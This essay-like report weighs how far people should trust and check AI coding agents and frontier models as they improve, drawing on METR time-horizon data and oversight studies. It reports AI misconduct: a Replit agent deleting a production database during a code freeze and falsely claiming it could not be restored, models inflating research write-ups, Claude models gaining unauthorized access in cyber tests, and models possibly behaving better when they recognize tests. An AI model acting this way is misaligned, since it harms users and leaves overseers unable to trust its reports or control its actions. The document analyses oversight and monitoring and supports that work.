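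The rate at which time horizons double is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that doubling times always changed by less than 10 per cent. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could become 12 or 62 hours.

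Even specialists struggle to keep their opinions current. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, she judged that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), because a new model had already reached about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. In November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to her original forecast, so her correction may have been premature, though again the tasks had changed.

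Knowing how many times longer a model's horizon has become does little to help a programmer decide whether to try a tool again. Suppose she gave up on one that failed half the time at her kind of task, and that a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks a fifth as long as its 50 per cent horizon. On a curve of METR's type, a fivefold rise in the horizon would then raise the odds of success from even to 4 to 1, or from 50 to 80 per cent. More generally, multiplying the horizon by k multiplies the odds by k to the power 0.86. The table shows the results if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, and the best choice at the costs assumed earlier.

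| Time since she gave up | Rise in horizon | Failure rate on her tasks | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 50% | Abandon |
| 4 months | 2.2 times | 34% | Check |
| 1 year | 10 times | 12% | Check |
| 2 years | 100 times | 1.8% | Check |
| 27 months | 180 times | 1.1% | Rely |

Her decision to abandon the tool would be out of date in less than four months. A policy of continuing to use newer versions and checking everything would remain the best one for about two years after checking first became worthwhile. Fast improvement is therefore a strong reason not to stay away from a tool, but a much weaker reason to stop checking its work.

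The horizon may grow more slowly on the programmer's own tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data from inside two AI companies. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If the horizon on her tasks doubles every seven months, as METR's did in its 2025 estimate, using the assistant and checking its work becomes worthwhile after about seven months instead of four, and using it without checking becomes worthwhile after about four years.

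### Half the time is not often enough

METR (2026) warns that people can't necessarily delegate every task shorter than a model's horizon. Some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time, because a failure is expensive or hard to spot. With the curve assumed above, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80 per cent of the time on 5.4-hour tasks, but reaches 98 per cent only on tasks of about 18 minutes.

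Even 18 minutes may be optimistic. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Breaking work into very short pieces may therefore make each piece only slightly safer. A 98 per cent success rate is also an average over many tasks, so a programmer can't use it to recognize the one output in fifty that is wrong.

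Success in these tests is also weaker evidence of useful work than a developer would want. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), software maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests, because of poor code quality or broken conventions. METR's update also included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

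Checking may also get harder as the tools improve. METR expects that a model needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more work. In the earlier calculation, the failure rate would fall, but each check would take more effort or catch a smaller share of failures. A programmer can see at once that a ten-line function crashes, but may need an afternoon to find the wrong assumption in a change to forty files.

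### A deleted database and an inflated result

The costs in the table above apply to an error that wastes a few hours. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software executives, faced a more serious error. He was building an application with an agent from the company Replit and had declared a code freeze, repeatedly instructing the agent in writing to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the production database anyway, including records of about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then produced a message stating that he could not restore the data, but he tried the restore function and recovered it.

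Lemkin had already caught the agent producing false data and was wary of it, with mixed results. His written warnings failed because nothing in the software enforced them. Reading the agent's work afterwards would have been too late to prevent the damage. But he recovered the data because he refused to accept the agent's report on the damage. Replit's chief executive apologized, and the company began separating development databases from production databases. This separation protects users even if they never read the agent's output.

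An agent's account of its own work can mislead in less obvious ways. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a way of training AI. The goal was to match a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The better model, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain after Epoch corrected for slower training. The other, Claude Fable 5, achieved no real improvement.

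Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. Each model had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If results vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average look about 1.5 points better than a typical one. Transcripts show that both models had recognized that this would inflate their scores. Sol's write-up left out the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing and only for some measures. Both write-ups also presented methods as new when they were based on earlier work.

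Epoch's researchers found this by going through the results and transcripts, and Owen and Bye conclude that a human would have to check all of such a model's research carefully. Someone who checked only the write-up would have found few outright falsehoods. The case shows that checking an agent's summary is a poor substitute for checking its work, although it was a single research problem, chosen to be very hard, and programmers mostly ask for things that are easier to test.

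### Approving less, interrupting more

In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people supervise Claude Code, its coding agent. By default, the program asks for permission before it edits files or runs most commands, but users can switch to approving everything automatically. New users did so in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users who had completed around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

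Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. (A turn is the work the agent does after a user's message.) Anthropic interprets this as users moving, as they gain experience, from approving each step beforehand to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction.

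Experienced users interrupt almost twice as often as beginners, which is evidence that they haven't simply stopped watching. But part of the increase may come from how they grant permission. A beginner can stop a bad action by refusing permission, while a user who approves everything in advance can stop one only by interrupting.

The figures also do not show that trust is calibrated. That would require knowing whether people interrupt when the agent is wrong and leave it alone when it is right, and how many errors they miss in the other 91 per cent of turns. A user could interrupt twice as often and still miss the same mistakes. Anthropic's own staff provide better evidence. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This would be expected if their trust followed the agent's actual performance,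 though they know the product unusually well.

Habit also plays a part. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approve 93 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. When the right answer is almost always yes, people learn to approve without reading, much as nurses learn to close alerts. For people who do this, switching to automatic approval removes a check that had already stopped working.

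The study compares people at different levels of experience, and only those whose early sessions went well enough to continue reach 750 sessions. Anyone who quit after the agent deleted a file is missing from the experienced group. Anthropic sells the agent, so it has a commercial interest in finding that experienced customers supervise it sensibly. It also holds the data, so outsiders can't easily check the finding.

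### Developers who came back

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, is a well-documented case of a quick return to coding agents. In October 2025 he released a small program for training chatbots that he had written almost entirely by hand, explaining that he had tried agents a few times and found them unhelpful on balance. By January 2026 he was reporting that he had written about 80 per cent of his code himself in November, with the help of autocomplete, but that agents had written about 80 per cent of it in December.

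He attributed the change mainly to better models. At METR's pace, horizons would have grown by only about half in the two months or so between his rejection of agents and his return, but that can be enough if a tool was already almost worth using. He still advised people to watch agents closely on any code they cared about, warning that they now made subtle conceptual errors instead of simple ones.

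Lemkin also went back to building software with Replit, although after the deletion he had publicly asked how anyone could use it for real work. By the time he returned, the company had separated the databases, which fixed the specific thing that had gone wrong. A user can confirm a fix like that more easily than a lower error rate.

Both men write about AI for large audiences and had reasons to keep trying new versions. A developer who gave up on coding assistants in 2024 and never tried them again has no change of mind to report, so published accounts will overstate how often people return. The developers who came back for METR's second experiment are a less public example, but they had kept using AI and had never believed it slowed them down.

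### Which developers are too wary

Developers are better placed than nurses or radiologists on the four questions set out at the start. Their tools have clearly improved at writing code that passes tests, but progress on design decisions and other matters of judgment is harder to establish. A year-old opinion that an agent can't write a working function therefore deserves much less weight than an equally old opinion that it organizes large programs poorly.

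Developers can also check whether a tool has improved more easily than nurses, who can't repeat last year's cases with the same patients. A programmer can save five tasks that a tool failed in March and rerun them in July on a copy of the code, where mistakes do no harm. She should judge the result by whether the code works and by the measured time the job took, because METR's participants badly misjudged their own speed.

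The number of errors that wariness stops is harder to estimate. People rejected the benchmark changes, restored Lemkin's data and corrected Epoch's results because they did not take the AI's output at face value, but no survey measures how many faults developers remove before anyone else sees them. The time that wariness takes is equally uncertain. In METR's first trial, developers spent more time checking and correcting AI output than the AI saved them, but nobody has good figures for the tools of late 2026.

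The 48 per cent who trust output they can easily verify are being suitably cautious for tools this reliable, and on the assumptions above their policy will remain suitable for some time. Costly disuse is most likely among the 12 per cent who don't trust AI for most of their work. Some of them will have tested a recent model on difficult code and found that it performed poorly, and others may object to something besides errors, as Paaßen and colleagues' insurance customer did. Those whose opinion rests on a model from 2024 or early 2025 are probably giving up useful help. Users who automatically approve every action risk trusting the tool too much. That risk is greatest when the agent can reach a production database, because a single failure there can outweigh months of saved time.

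## Overseeing AI systems as they become more capable

A programmer who distrusts her coding agent usually worries that it can't do the job, and that worry should fade as models improve. But AI systems also sometimes fail at tasks they could have done properly, because they pursue a result their overseers did not want, a tendency researchers call misalignment. Greater ability is no reason to worry less about misalignment and may justify more concern.

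### Failures of ability and failures of aim

In its *Technical primer* (2026), the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, similarly distinguishes mistakes from unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. The primer adds that a system can do more harm when it has more access and its task has higher stakes.

Suppose a more capable version replaces a system that fails on 5 per cent of its tasks. The failure rate might fall to 0.5 per cent if the failures came from lack of ability, but stay at 5 per cent if they came from the system's aims. Each failure might also do ten times the damage, because people give a more capable system more important work. Checks might catch only half of the failures, because that work is harder to follow. The table shows the value per use at the costs assumed earlier.

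| System | Failure rate | Loss per uncaught failure | Share caught by checking | Relying | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | 5% | 200 | 90% | 0 | 6 |
| New version, failures of ability | 0.5% | 200 | 90% | 9 | 6.9 |
| New version, failures of aim | 5% | 2,000 | 50% | −90 | −43 |

The overseer can stop checking if the system's failures are failures of ability, but if they are failures of aim, she should take it off the task unless the benefit per use has risen more than fivefold. Better training can make failures of aim rarer too, but she would need separate evidence that this had happened.

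It can be hard to tell which kind of failure has occurred. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. A model that takes real targets for simulated ones has made a mistake that a better model might avoid, but its aims may also have been at fault. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists critics' complaints, including one about a letter to Congress in which the company called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic later walked the letter back.

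A separate incident is harder to attribute to this kind of mistake, because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of its task in 9 of 43 test runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. A more skilled system could easily have done more harm in the same situation.

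### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. The nonprofit METR reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

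The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This kind of reassurance becomes outdated as models improve. METR's reviews of a different risk, that AI could automate research and development, show how quickly this can happen. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, because other evidence showed that the model couldn't automate this work. METR found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate, partly because it relied on a small staff survey in which the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". By November, the safety margin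 had narrowed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Overseers may also not notice when the reassurance expires, since Kinniment and colleagues warn that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

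Anthropic's August report also treats experience with earlier models as evidence that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the current ones. As with self-driving cars, that inference depends on updates not having made the system worse, and the report lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

An earlier model's failures can also affect the assessment of later models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, released in September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, because the recent incidents, which involved earlier models, had made the company less certain. Littlewood and Wright likewise recommended keeping past failures in the record for repaired reactor software.

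### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the value of a clean test

In November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. Before release, the model had converted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check in 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that in a test of whether a model stays within the limits set for it, Mythos 5.2 overstepped them in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5.

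However, Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the company and AISI had already disagreed about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because training had improved them or because they had recognized that they were being evaluated.

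Suppose Mythos 5.2 behaves well whenever it recognizes a test and otherwise behaves exactly like Mythos 5. Test recognition would then explain the whole drop in the rate, from 39 per cent to 3, only if the model recognized about 92 per cent of the scenarios as tests.

Estimates of how often a model recognizes that it is being tested vary widely. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. Recognition at that level would lower a rate of 39 per cent only to about 22 per cent, so most of the improvement would be real. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation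 in 96 per cent of cases. If considering the possibility were enough to change the model's behavior, this could hide a complete lack of improvement.

Nobody has shown that it is enough. These figures also come from different tests, and cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic offers almost no estimate of how much, or even in which direction, test awareness changes the model's behavior. A model that suspects a test might be more careful, or it might be less careful because it thinks the situation isn't real.

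A run of tests without failures is weaker evidence if the model recognizes some of them as tests. Ordinarily, if a model overstepped in 9 of 43 runs, 13 clean runs by its successor would be good evidence of some improvement, because an unimproved model would manage that only about one time in twenty. Similarly, 3,000 clean tests would normally support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. But if the model recognized 43 per cent of the tests and always behaved well in those, the remaining 1,710 would support only a rate below about 1 in 570 for situations it doesn't recognize as tests. If it recognized 96 per cent, the remaining 120 would support only a rate below 1 in 40. Even these figures assume that the unrecognized tests resemble real use.

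If lasting wariness protects people, overseers should decide how much to check based on how much damage a failure could do. A period without observed failures can lower their estimate of how often the system fails, but it doesn't reduce the damage from each failure. If a failure would only waste an hour, they can reasonably move from checking everything to checking a sample. No failure-free period of realistic length justifies ending the checks on work where a failure could be catastrophic.

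A record can also show no incidents because nobody looked in the right place. Anthropic found the first three of its four cybersecurity incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 test transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, and found the fourth incident, from January, in them.

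### More transcripts than people can read

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

People could not have done this, because reading the 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would take about 150,000 hours, or some 85 years of full-time work. There was one known incident for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts, a far lower yield than that of the first Epic sepsis model's alerts. A person reading that many harmless transcripts would probably stop paying attention long before reaching an incident.

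Reviewers also have a growing amount of work to check. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites METR's estimate that AI makes research and development inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and perhaps up to three times as fast. Reviewers whose own work hasn't sped up as much have less time for each result.

According to AISI, it is typical to use one advanced AI agent to monitor another. The strongest reason to think that wariness of AI can be wasteful even in oversight is that overseers who refuse AI monitors because an earlier one failed will leave most of the work unread. Overseers who install a monitor but ignore its warnings, as clinicians ignored sepsis alerts, will have the same gap in oversight while believing that they have closed it.

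But an AI monitor needs checking too. Claude was reviewing transcripts of Claude models, so it may have shared some of their blind spots. It found all four known incidents again, which was a useful but small test, since a monitor that catches only half of such incidents would find all four about one time in sixteen.

People can't make up for this only by reading a sample of the transcripts the monitor cleared. If they read 3,000 and found nothing, about 9,000 of the 9.2 million could still contain something serious. A better method is to measure the monitor's sensitivity by mixing known examples of bad conduct into its workload and counting how many it flags.

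### What Article 14 leaves out

European law focuses more on overreliance than on disuse. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, including many used in medicine and hiring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Once the article applies, overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article defines as a tendency toward "automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

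The article protects an overseer's power to disregard an output but doesn't warn about disuse, the tendency to disregard correct outputs. Nurses who close every alert unread, for example, show no automation bias, but they miss the correct alerts.

The hospital would still struggle to claim effective oversight. Under Article 14, overseers are supposed to monitor how a system operates, and the article's stated aim of reducing risks to health extends to patients whose correct alerts nobody read. Lawyers could argue that the article covers disuse, but they would have to infer this from its wording.

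Making people aware of the bias the article does name also does little to reduce it, as the warnings in the Paderborn and Berlin experiments showed. A provider could satisfy the wording with a training slide, but staff would probably learn more from examples of the system's actual errors.

Article 14 is closer to the protective view in two other respects. It makes oversight proportionate to a system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. And when a remote biometric system identifies someone, for example from a camera image, at least two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, however many earlier matches were correct. There are some exceptions for police and border authorities.

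### Trust between AI agents

If AI systems check one another's work, their own response to failure matters. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured this response in a game. Four agents must assemble a four-part password, and each knows only one part. An agent can pay a coin to check another part, or submit a password. A wrong password eliminates the agent that submits it, but if no agent submits a password, the game eliminates one at random. Three of the agents run on the model being tested, and the fourth follows a script, so Chen could decide when it would be wrong.

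Chen treats a drop in checking as a sign of trust. Chen compares each model with the same model playing without memory of earlier games, because some models check more than others to begin with. The table shows the average number of checks per game.

| Model | No memory | Partner always right | Partner wrong in first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
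| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The four more capable models checked 60 to 85 per cent less when their partner was always right. After a failure, most models checked more than they did with a perfect partner. This extra checking declined slowly over the following games, and most models were still doing some of it after eleven. A single early failure did not change Sonnet's average, but when the partner was right for three games and then wrong twice, Sonnet's average rose to 2.9 checks per game and Opus's to 2.5.

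Clustered failures left more suspicion than scattered ones. When the partner failed in the first two games, Sonnet aimed 57 per cent of its checks at that partner, compared with 24 per cent when the failures came in games one and five. For Opus the figures were 53 and 37 per cent. Clustering changed whom these models checked but hardly changed the total number of checks. The pattern is less clear when the cluster came later. With failures in games four and five, Opus aimed only 27 per cent of its checks at the partner, though that average includes the three games before the first failure.

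A cluster of failures deserves less weight than scattered failures if it had one temporary cause, but more if it is a sign of a lasting fault. The agents couldn't tell which applied, so their stronger reaction to the cluster is not clearly a mistake.

In the games where the partner sometimes failed, Gemini 2.5 Flash checked more than any other model, 5.6 times per game, but its agents survived only 44 per cent of the time. Almost all of its losses happened because nobody submitted a password. GPT-5.1 checked 1.9 times per game and survived 84 per cent of the time. Chen concludes that requiring agents to check each other as much as possible is not a safety policy.

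That conclusion depends on the game, which penalizes delay. Flash was also one of the two smaller models, so its poor results may have had other causes. The puzzles were simple arithmetic, Chen ran each condition only five or ten times, and newer models have since replaced those in the study. The partner's errors were scripted, so they resemble failures of ability more than bad goals. A monitor that looks for rare, severe misconduct should not cut its checks by 85 per cent after a few good games, even if doing so is efficient for teammates solving puzzles.

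Chen's more practical proposal is to measure these habits before anyone deploys a model in a team. Operators could then use logs of which agent checks which to spot a monitor that has almost stopped checking, or one that still checks everything months after a brief outage.

### Restoring permissions

Several proposals aim to guard against the next failure without giving up a system that now works. One is to restore permissions when specified conditions are met, however long that takes. AISI did this with its own work after the incident with Mythos 5. It paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and named three changes to make before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, about eight weeks after the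 incident report, reports that AISI had made all three changes and could resume most testing.

These conditions suit failures in which a model pursues the wrong goal, because they don't depend on the model having improved. Tighter limits on internet access, for example, reduce the harm whatever the model is trying to do. But completing a list shows only that the changes were made, and AISI acknowledges that work remains.

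Another proposal is to retest each new version, so that old failures and successes don't count for too much. The main objection is that small increases in risk can add up. If overseers accept each version as long as it is no more than 20 per cent riskier than the last, five versions can make the system about two and a half times as risky. Overseers could prevent this by also comparing every version with a fixed limit, but they would have to set the limit in advance. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic does not make clear what result in its biological tests would have triggered the next threshold. He also doubts that this kind of testing would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened, though he thinks Mythos 5.2 probably didn't make one.

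Retesting also takes time, and Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 came out only ten weeks apart. Developers who test their own models have an interest in the result, a problem that outside evaluators can help with. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But the assessment covered a single month, and METR's later reviews show how much the findings can change in half a year. Outside evaluators also don't solve the problem of models that recognize tests.

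Overseers can also grant permissions task by task. An agent that has written good tests for six months might run them without approval but still need permission to change a customer database. This matches trust to the evidence more closely than a single decision about the whole system. If the agent fails at one task, people can also keep using it for work it does well, which avoids much of the harm of disuse.

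Granting an AI agent more permissions as it proves reliable protects better against failures caused by a lack of ability than against those caused by the wrong aims. Success on harmless tasks shows that an agent is able to do them, but it is weaker evidence of how the agent will behave with access to something valuable. Permissions can also combine, so an agent that may read confidential files and send email can do harm that neither permission allows on its own.

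If people must decide on every permission, they will start approving requests without reading them, as users of coding agents already seem to do. Overseers can avoid some of this by having software enforce routine limits and asking a person only about actions that would be hard to undo. That person would then have few enough requests to read each one properly, but this depends on someone having correctly judged in advance which actions would be hard to undo.
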